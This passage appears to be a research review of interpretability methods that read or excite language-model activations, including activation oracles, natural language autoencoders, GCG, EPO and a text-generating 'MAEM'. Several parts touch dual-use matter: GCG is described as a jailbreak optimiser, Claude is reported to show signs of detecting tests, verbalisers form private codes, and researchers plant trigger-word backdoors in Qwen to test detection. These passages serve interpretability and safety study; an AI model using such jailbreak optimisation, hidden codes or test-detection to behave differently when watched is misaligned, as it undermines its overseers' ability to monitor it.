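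The last two rows come from a version with at most ten possible answers per attribute, which makes guessing easier. The final row is still the most damaging, because the verbaliser gave the "right" answers about as often when the target had not learned the facts as when it had. Its success in the row above is therefore no evidence that it was reading the facts from the activations.

The failures are harder to interpret because the activations may not have contained the facts in an easily extractable form. A linear probe trained on the target's activations averaged only about 25% on the version with ten answers.

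### Controlling for the prompt and for prior knowledge

Another way to rule out the prompt as the source of an oracle's answers is to record activations at the same words in different contexts. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) gave a model two versions of a problem, one complete and one missing information such as the length and width of a swimming pool. They recorded activations at neutral phrases that occurred in the model's reasoning on both versions, such as "That means we only need to". If the oracle had detected the difference in the model's state, it should have answered differently for the two versions. It gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases and never correctly identified the missing information.

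This experiment is strong evidence against that oracle on that task, but oracles are sometimes sensitive to the model's state. When Jakkli and colleagues pushed the model's activations slightly towards the concept of a pirate, the oracle detected the change before it was visible in the model's writing. Bauer and colleagues also found that an oracle's tendency to answer "no" can hide what it detects. On a test for answers that flatter the user, its accuracy was 50%, but its relative scores for "yes" and "no" ranked a flattering answer above an ordinary one 83% of the time.

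Karvonen and colleagues addressed the objection about prior knowledge by running their own version of the imaginary-people test, with shuffled attributes. The oracles were trained only on the original models, so they could not have learned the new facts. Accuracy for the open models rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with the full training set, and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. This is evidence that verbalisers can extract information that only the target model contains, though not reliably.

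NLAs also pass some tests of this kind. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLAs lose little explained variance when applied to lightly fine-tuned copies of the target model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs to models with a secret word. The NLAs had never trained on these models, and the four prompts used did not contain the word, but the descriptions still included it at 14% to 27% of token positions. The NLAs therefore could not have been restating the prompt or recalling the secret from training.

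Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language from either the original text or the NLA's descriptions. They tried 32 wordings, and for almost every one, Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions. The activations apparently encoded clues that Qwen couldn't use when it answered from the text. The text also contained the information, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone.

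Bazzani and Mossing cite another, less encouraging study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which NLAs and other methods that read activations did no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's answer.

### What reconstruction checks

A false description can still let the reconstructor recover an activation, although irrelevant words shouldn't help. Suppose a verbaliser always writes "cat" for activations about dogs and "dog" for activations about cats. If the reconstructor learns the same swap, it can recover the activations as accurately as it would from true descriptions.

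Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found such private codes in all five runs of standard training, in small artificial settings where the true content was known. A reconstructor that had not trained with the verbaliser exposed the codes, because it did not depend on the false wording in the same way. This result is worse than what Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found with their paraphrases, but paraphrasing would leave the swap intact, because a paraphrase of "cat" still means cat.

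Dingeto tested a released NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B by changing one specific claim at a time to a false alternative and measuring whether the reconstruction got worse. It got worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The share of claims that reflect information in the activation is probably higher, because the test often misses information that the activation does encode. Paraphrasing preserved the reconstruction and masking the important words ruined it, so the reconstruction score seems to depend on the general subject rather than on individual facts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to verify single claims.

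Dingeto proposes to solve the problem by training the target model so that simple probes can read chosen information from its activations. In the artificial settings, this eliminated the codes and made new verbalisers state the chosen information almost perfectly. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, they stated it correctly only 44% to 46% of the time, though still far more often than without the training. The method also requires researchers to decide in advance what should be readable and to change the model they want to understand.

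A true description of an activation may not explain what the activation does. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make this argument in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* about evidence that Claude suspects it is being tested. Anthropic found signs of this suspicion in NLA descriptions for 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, but for less than 1% of sampled ordinary conversations. Making the test prompts more realistic tended to reduce the signs. Šekrst and Geld point out that an activation encoding only how artificial a prompt looks would show the same pattern. The experiments are good evidence that the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but weaker evidence that it holds the belief the descriptions attribute to it.

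### Rewarding accurate descriptions

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, September 2026) tries to reduce invented content by separating reading an activation from answering questions about it. Its method, AVPO, first reconstructs the source text from one activation, without access to any question. A separate language model then answers questions from the reconstruction alone, so a person can inspect the text the answer is based on.

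After ordinary training on reconstruction, the researchers sampled eight versions of each text. They scored each version by how well it could be used to answer questions about the text's overall meaning and details, and by whether it preserved names and numbers. They then trained the model further to make better versions more likely relative to worse ones. Training only on the better versions, without this comparison, brought little improvement.

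For activations from Llama 3.1 8B, AVPO raised the overall score from 0.389 to 0.624, while the best earlier verbaliser scored 0.492. AVPO outperformed that verbaliser by 17.1 percentage points on overall meaning and 9.3 on details. On summaries of patients' notes, it invented a name 10% of the time, compared with 87% to 99% for three earlier methods.

It mostly did this by leaving names out. AVPO gave the correct name only 3% of the time, and its accuracy on patients' sex fell from 96% before the preference training to 70%, the level achievable without any information about the patient. Its texts also became repetitive. More fundamentally, the training rewards agreement with the source text, so it reduces invention but doesn't resolve the objection that a verbaliser may reveal nothing beyond the prompt.

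Bazzani and Mossing added a similar reward to NLAs, in which Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the descriptions' claims agreed with the text and its likely continuations. When they applied it throughout training, the descriptions made fewer false claims, largely because they became vague. When they used it only for a final 50 rounds, the claims became substantially more accurate and only slightly vaguer. The judge could not check claims about the model's reasoning, so those received neither reward nor penalty.

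### What descriptions and example inputs can express

A description in words can state a generalisation, a relationship or an expectation. For example, "The model treats the user as a Russian speaker" states who is making an assumption and whom it is about. A set of inputs with similar activations might all lead the model to make that assumption, but a reader would have to pick it out from everything else the inputs share.

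Example inputs can show patterns that have no convenient name, and how strongly an activation encodes each one. "The tens digits add up to 9" would be a true description of one activation in InversionView's addition model, but it would omit the weaker information about the exact digits, which the nearest inputs revealed.

Hand-written counterexamples, which Huang and colleagues used to test their own readings of InversionView's samples, could test a verbaliser's descriptions too.

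## Generating text that excites a direction in a language model

Activation maximisation could in principle generate text that excites a chosen direction, and a forward pass would measure how strongly the text excites it. But gradient ascent works by making small changes to the input, and a token cannot be changed slightly the way a pixel can.

The ascent can work on a token's embedding instead, as SIPIT's search does, but the result is hard to turn back into a token. Suppose a model has three tokens, whose embeddings are the single numbers 1, 2 and 4. A unit's activation is 0 for the first two tokens and 3 for the third, but it reaches 10 at 2.4, where there is no token. If the ascent ends at 2.4, the nearest token is the one at 2, which doesn't activate the unit at all, even though the token at 4 activates it most.

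Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, found a gap of this kind in 924 neurons of the language model BERT. They optimised a single input position, allowing any mixture of the 30,522 vocabulary items. The optimised inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, while the best real word for each neuron averaged 1.3. The optimised inputs also resembled no word. Their average cosine similarity to the nearest word was 0.12, compared with 0.15 between "sofa" and "unit" and 0.67 between "sofa" and "couch". For 99.7% of the neurons, the word nearest to the optimised input was not the word that excited the neuron most.

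Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons do not encode words. The 3% figure is weak evidence for this, because no text can produce the embeddings that reached 42.5. These embeddings may be like the static that excites image classifiers, as the researchers acknowledge. Groups of neurons gave more readable results. For each of 100 words, the researchers took the 250 neurons that the word excited most, relative to each neuron's maximum, and optimised their average activation. The word nearest to the result was the original in 67% of cases, but it was never the original with groups of ten neurons.

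### Swapping one token at a time

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method that Zou and colleagues developed in 2023 to make chatbots produce forbidden content, keeps real tokens throughout and uses the gradient only to suggest replacements. If a token has embedding e, and g is the gradient of the activation with respect to that embedding, then swapping in a token with embedding e′ changes the activation by roughly

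g · (e′ − e)

For example, let the current token's embedding e be (1, 0) and the gradient g be (2, −1). Swapping in a token at (2, 0.5) should raise the activation by about 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, and swapping in a token at (0, −1) should lower it by about 1. One backward pass gives the gradient at every position, so scoring the whole vocabulary takes little compute. But these estimates are accurate only for small changes, and two tokens' embeddings can be far apart. GCG therefore uses the scores to make a shortlist of swaps, runs a sample of them through the model and keeps the best.

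The resulting prompts are usually gibberish. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, added a penalty for unnatural text:

score = f(t) − λ × (average surprise of the tokens in t)

Here f(t) is the activation that the prompt t produces. A token's surprise is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a language model gives it after the preceding tokens. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, their surprises are 0.69 and 3.91, which average 2.30. With an activation of 5 and a λ of 1, the score is 2.70.

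The best λ varies from one neuron to another, so their algorithm, evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), keeps eight prompts, each with its own λ between 0.1 and 10. At every step it makes 32 variants of each prompt by changing one token, then, for each λ, selects the best of all 256 variants. The output ranges from fairly natural prompts that excite the neuron moderately to garbled ones that excite it strongly.

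Thompson and colleagues tested EPO on Pythia-12B, using prompts of 12 tokens. One neuron in layer 10 responded to "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple". Combinations such as "ie example, if" also excited it, which suggests that it adds up evidence from several phrases. Few of these combinations would appear in a corpus. EPO's prompts that were about as predictable as ordinary text produced activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the best examples from 500 million tokens.

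However, the same neuron responded to many unrelated prompts when its activation was below 5. A neuron in layer 3 had no obvious theme even at its strongest activations, which came from words like "modules", numbered lists and "depending". The researchers also used EPO to excite random directions in the residual stream. When any prompt was allowed, EPO excited these directions more strongly than text found by searching 100 million tokens, but it did slightly worse than the search when they accepted only reasonably natural prompts.

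The search also gets stuck easily. In 60 runs on the "example" neuron from different random starts, the highest activation each run reached ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. One cause is that many words consist of two tokens. Changing only one of them makes the text less natural and may not raise the activation, so the search never goes on to change both, even when that would help.

### Better searches for sparse-autoencoder features

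Later work turned from neurons to SAE features. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) tried to escape such dead ends by changing many tokens at once. One version of their method periodically asks GPT-4o to rewrite EPO's prompts. Another keeps the tokens that excite the feature most and has a second language model fill in the rest. On 205 features of two language models, ordinary EPO beat the strongest corpus example 95% of the time, and the fill-in version beat ordinary EPO on 60% of features.

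Some of the prompts corrected a misleading impression of what a feature responds to. One feature's corpus examples were mostly about recent celebrities, but famous people from the past excited it more. An automatic description of another feature had missed that it fires mainly on the number "1". The researchers counted only prompts with an average surprise between 3 and 9, a range they matched to human writing. The upper limit still seems high, since Thompson and colleagues measured an average of 3.7 for ordinary 12-token passages, with a standard deviation of 1.1, though on a different model.

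*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) examined why GCG fails. For features of Gemma 2 2B, it checked how the gradient had ranked the swaps on GCG's shortlist that raised the activation. Small improvements were spread almost evenly across the shortlist, although the largest gains were more common near the top. Two runs from the same prompt could also give quite different results.

The ADAPT algorithm first builds prompts from tokens to which the model assigns high probability. It then alternates between token swaps guided by gradients and swaps based on the model's predictions. It keeps three groups of prompts separate so that one early high-scoring prompt doesn't displace all the others. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70% of 486 features, and higher than EPO on 79%. EPO ran for only 50 steps in this comparison, compared with 300 in the original experiments, so it may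 need more steps.

Making GCG's prompts more fluent did not make them easier to understand. When three raters judged prompts for 60 features, a moderate fluency penalty barely changed their ratings, and stronger penalties only lowered the activation. The raters could nearly always recognise a feature's pattern in prompts that excited it more than any corpus example did. But the raters, one of whom was an author, had already seen an explanation of the feature and its best corpus examples, so they only had to judge whether a prompt showed a known pattern, which is much easier than working out an unknown one.

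A search can also optimise for goals that nobody has collected examples of. Cardoso and colleagues maximised a feature for Marvel films and a feature for magnets together, and obtained a prompt containing "Stark magnet" (Tony Stark is a Marvel character).

### What a corpus leaves out

Most researchers still use corpus search. They run the model over a large body of text, record how strongly each token excites each direction, and keep the passages that excite each direction most. The passages are natural text, and one scan covers thousands of directions.

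The sentences that activate a neuron most strongly depend on which text is searched. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a neuron whose top sentences seemed to be about song titles in one collection but had nothing to do with them in a set of 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia. According to the survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), the neurons in that study showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections. Each collection contains only a small part of possible English, so its top sentences may show only part of what a neuron responds to.

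Searching a larger corpus also gives closer matches. De Schamphelaere and colleagues searched a corpus for passages whose activations pointed in nearly the same direction as a given activation. Each doubling of the corpus, from 1.25 million to 10 million tokens, raised the average cosine similarity by about 0.025, with no sign of levelling off.

### Training a model to write the examples

GCG and EPO start afresh for every direction. In November 2026, De Schamphelaere and colleagues introduced a language model that writes the text directly, which they call a maximally-activating example metamodel, or MAEM. It starts as a copy of the model under study, here Qwen3.6-27B. Given a direction v, it writes a short text x, known as an exemplar. The original model then reads the text, and the score is

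s(v, x) = the highest value of cos(v, hₜ(x)) over all tokens t

where hₜ(x) is the residual stream at token t in layer 42. For example, let v be (1, 0), and let the activations at a text's three tokens be (0, 2), (3, 4) and (4, 3). Their cosines with v are 0, 0.6 and 0.8, so the score is 0.8. Only the best token counts.

The MAEM receives v in the same way as an activation oracle, at a placeholder token after the second layer. Training has two stages:

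1. In supervised training, the MAEM learns to write a known text for each of 8 million directions. Half are activations from web text, paired with the passage of 8 to 64 tokens that produced them. The other half come from an SAE, paired with corpus passages that strongly excite the feature.
2. In reinforcement learning, it writes eight texts for each direction. Its reward is the score over the last 16 tokens, minus a small penalty for length. As with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), training favours the texts with above-average rewards.

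A MAEM receives the same reward for any text that produces the right activation, unlike the decoders in InversionView and InverseScope. It also accepts directions that have no original input, such as SAE features. Neither stage needs labels or a second network to judge the output, because the reward comes from the frozen model under study. Anyone can repeat the measurement on a finished exemplar with one forward pass.

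### How closely the exemplars match

Raw cosines can exaggerate a match, because the activations in a layer tend to share a large component. For example, the activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but if the layer's average is (10, 0), they differ from it in opposite directions. Subtracting the average first gives a centred cosine of −1. De Schamphelaere and colleagues report centred values.

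On 400 activations from unseen English web text, the MAEM's exemplars had an average centred cosine of 0.80 with the target. The best of 64 exemplars averaged 0.87, while the best passages from a 10-million-token corpus averaged 0.60. In another test, on 486 activations, the averages were 0.76 for the exemplars, 0.85 for the best of 64 and 0.57 for the corpus passages. The better of two outputs from an NLA reached 0.61 in that test.

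One target came from a sentence about how milk varies between mothers, cut off just after "milk from different mothers contained". A MAEM exemplar included the phrase "different mothers' guts contained different bacteria". It was about guts instead of milk, but kept the mothers, the variation between them and the unfinished statement about contents.

A 10-million-token corpus is small by current standards. If the gain per doubling of the corpus stayed constant, which the researchers do not assume, a corpus search would match a single exemplar at a little under 2 billion tokens and the best of eight at about 10 billion. Tigges and colleagues had a corpus of that size when they looked for text that excites neurons. The MAEM's advantage over corpus search may therefore be largely that it takes less compute. Once trained, it wrote 64 exemplars in 3.4 seconds of GPU time. The corpus scan took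 6.3 seconds per direction, but only because 512 directions shared it.

GCG and EPO did much worse, scoring 0.39 and 0.40 on 64 of the targets, and took 82 and 280 times as long as the MAEM. But both searches optimised the uncentred cosine and used only 32 tokens and a random start, so these figures do not show the best a search could achieve.

The exemplars read fairly naturally. An independent language model assigned them slightly higher probability than the passages that produced the target activations. A judge rated them at least as coherent as the original passages in 67% of comparisons, but preferred the original more often than the exemplar.

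The researchers also tested the MAEM on 21 sources covering eight languages other than English, eight programming languages and mathematics. The MAEM had trained only on English web text, although the Qwen model it started from had probably seen all these kinds of text. It did better than a search of each source's own corpus on 12 sources and worse on 7, including Hindi, Thai and SQL, with no clear difference on the other 2. It also did worse on the proof languages Lean and Isabelle, where the search was easier because over 30% of the target passages also appeared word for word in the corpus. For Greek, language-identification software recognised only 36% of the best exemplars as Greek. Either the software struggled with short passages, or text in another language had produced similar activations.

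For random directions, the cosine averaged only 0.05. The method therefore needs a direction that some text comes close to producing.

### Identifying concepts

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the residual stream to push a model's output towards a concept. De Schamphelaere and colleagues made 334 by subtracting the average activation over texts that don't express a concept from the average over texts that do. They made another 119 for personality traits and attitudes by a different method. They then gave a language model eight texts from each interpretation method and had it choose the matching concept from ten options.

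The researchers also used the prompts that Anthropic had released with the J-lens, in which a concept influences the model without appearing in the text. There they counted how often any of eight outputs named it:

| Task | MAEM | NLA | J-lens | Corpus search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the concept of a steering vector | 95.8% | 92.8% | 85.3% | 61.4% |
| Identify a trait or attitude | 83.7% | 85.7% | 71.4% | 51.3% |
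| Name the unstated subject of a short passage | 28.4% | 48.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Name the unstated middle step of a question | 50.0% | 81.5% | 20.7% | 31.5% |
| Name a topic mentioned in the instructions | 40.5% | 38.1% | 4.8% | 2.4% |

The MAEM and the NLA did not differ significantly on either kind of steering vector. The MAEM's texts were about a quarter as long as the NLA's, and a single one was enough to identify the concept 93.7% of the time. However, the test was fairly easy because it involved choosing from ten options, and its 334 concepts excluded code and mathematics. On 38 mathematical concepts, the MAEM scored 42% and the NLA 50%.

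An exemplar can also be correct and still mislead the reader. For a steering vector that represented structured lists, all 64 exemplars were lists, but their items were about politics, so the judge chose a concept based on the content rather than the format.

The NLA did clearly better at naming unstated subjects and middle steps. Its outputs were longer, but it still did better when the researchers cut them to 64 tokens. For a question about the ocean beside the country most famous for Carnival, the NLA named Brazil in all eight outputs, while the MAEM wrote a similar question about Jamaica in seven of its eight. A question about Jamaica's ocean probably produces much the same activation at its last word, so getting the country right would do little to raise the MAEM's score. The MAEM did better on a question whose middle step was Indonesia, which it named seven times, while the NLA named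 Australia or New Zealand instead. Even there, the cosine peaked at the last word of each exemplar and was close to zero at "Indonesia".

The J-lens read only layer 42 in these tests. Combining its output from eight layers raised its score on middle steps from 20.7% to 41.3%.

### A reading that the forward pass could not confirm

In another test, the researchers planted hidden behaviour in Qwen by adding pairs of directions, one to detect a trigger word and the other to write a response into the residual stream. In one case, "Norway" led to the words "rage, hate, destroy". At least one of the planted words appeared in 85% of the texts the MAEM generated from the writing direction alone, averaged over 32 such pairs, compared with 2% of corpus passages. Both figures are upper bounds, because the researchers tried each direction and its opposite and kept the better result.

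However, the MAEM's texts hardly excited these directions. In the 16 pairs the researchers measured, the best of 16 exemplars had an average cosine of 0.066, about the same as the 0.065 that the best corpus passage reached for a random direction. A forward pass would therefore have given no reason to believe the texts were right. The researchers knew they were right because they had planted the words. In this case the MAEM worked more like a verbaliser, whose output can be informative but has to be checked in some other way.

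It did worse when the trigger was a three-digit code. It named the planted response in 21% of its texts and never gave the code.

### Features that the MAEM could not excite

The most systematic test took 512 features from an SAE that was not used to train the MAEM. For 89% of the features, at least one of eight exemplars activated the feature, and for 31%, the best of the eight activated it more strongly than any passage in the 10-million-token corpus did. For 6.5% of the features, none of 64 exemplars worked. The success rate depends on the SAE. With a dictionary of 2 million features instead of 131,000, at least one of eight exemplars worked for only 18% of the rarest quarter of the features tested and 79% of the most common quarter.

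The MAEM failed most often on rare features, but its failure rate also varied with the kind of feature. In a sample of about 2,000 features, it failed on 1.6% of those for a topic and 4.5% of those for a word. It failed on 25% of those for a place in a list or table, 34% of those for text that repeats an earlier passage, and 38% of those for a position in a standard template.

Text that activates these features exists. The features that failed were active a median of 2,760 times in a scan of 61 million tokens. When the researchers gave another language model 16 corpus passages for each feature, but not the direction, it wrote text that activated 84.5% of the rarest quarter of features, compared with 62.4% for the MAEM.

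Further training on corpus text for features the MAEM had failed to activate made its coverage worse. The share of features it could not activate rose from 11.6% to 25.5%, because it lost the ability to activate many more features than it learned to activate.

### Strong examples and narrow descriptions

Exemplars that excite a feature strongly may still show only part of what it responds to. To test this, the researchers had a language model describe each feature from either 16 exemplars or 16 corpus passages, then use the description to judge which of 40 new passages activate the feature. With descriptions based on exemplars, the model accepted only 38% of the passages that activate the feature, compared with 71% with descriptions based on corpus passages. It correctly rejected 99% of the passages that don't activate the feature, compared with 91%.

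One feature responds to reports of scientific findings. The MAEM's exemplars all mentioned analyses that identified "dozens" or "numerous" known compounds, so the description based on them was about computational analyses that discover compounds. The corpus passages also covered genes, disease and drug research, which led to a broader and more accurate description. The best exemplar had an activation of 17.0 and the best corpus passage 15.7, so choosing between the two sets by activation alone would have favoured the one that led to the worse description.

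Maximising activation encourages a generator to write only the kind of text that activates a feature most. Suppose a feature's activation is 10 for reports about compounds, 9 for genes and 8 for fossils, and each topic makes up a third of the passages that activate it. The generator should write only about compounds, and a description of its output would miss two thirds of those passages. As with the image theorems, finding where a function is highest does not show how it behaves elsewhere.

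The exemplars were less varied than corpus passages. A score that estimates the number of distinct texts among eight, from 1 if all are the same to 8 if they are unrelated, was 2.2 for the MAEM and 2.9 for corpus passages. Choosing the most varied 16 of the 64 exemplars instead of the strongest 16 raised the share of accepted passages only to about 40%, so most of the missing variety was probably absent from all 64.

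Weak activations do not explain the whole shortfall. Fewer passages matched the exemplar-based descriptions at every level of activation, including 29 percentage points fewer at the highest. The test somewhat favours corpus search, because the new passages were also ordinary text. Using an NLA's outputs as the examples gave about the same result as using exemplars.

### Whether a direction can be read without its context

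De Schamphelaere and colleagues suggest that no model could interpret some features from a single direction, because the direction does not determine the context in which the feature fires. For instance, a feature for the third column of a table is active only when the preceding text contains a table, and its direction may contain little sign of that.

The high failure rates for templates, lists and repeated text fit this idea, as does the success of the language model that saw corpus passages. But that model differed from the MAEM in its task as well as in the information it received, and it may have been better at writing structured text. The failed retraining is also ambiguous. It made the MAEM worse on features unrelated to the new examples, so the training method may have been at fault.

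The conjecture also can't be strictly true. A direction and the frozen model together determine how strongly any text excites that direction, and therefore the contexts in which it fires. It may still be impossible for a generator to work out those contexts from the direction in one attempt.

The researchers predict that NLAs and activation oracles will also fail unusually often on the features the MAEM misses. This is worth checking, but shared failures would not settle the question, because all three methods insert a vector into a similar language model and so could share a weakness.

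A search such as ADAPT would be a more direct test. It starts with only the direction but can try thousands of texts and measure each one. The researchers did not run a search on these features. If a search succeeded where the MAEM failed, the MAEM would have failed because it had only one attempt, not because it lacked information. If the search failed too, the result would be harder to interpret, because token searches often get stuck.

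Another test would supply the context separately from the direction. Researchers could train two otherwise identical generators, giving one only the direction and the other also the part of a passage before the feature becomes active, such as the first rows of a table. As a control, they would pair some directions with the wrong beginnings. If the conjecture is correct, the right beginning should help much more with features for lists, templates and repetition than with features for topics.
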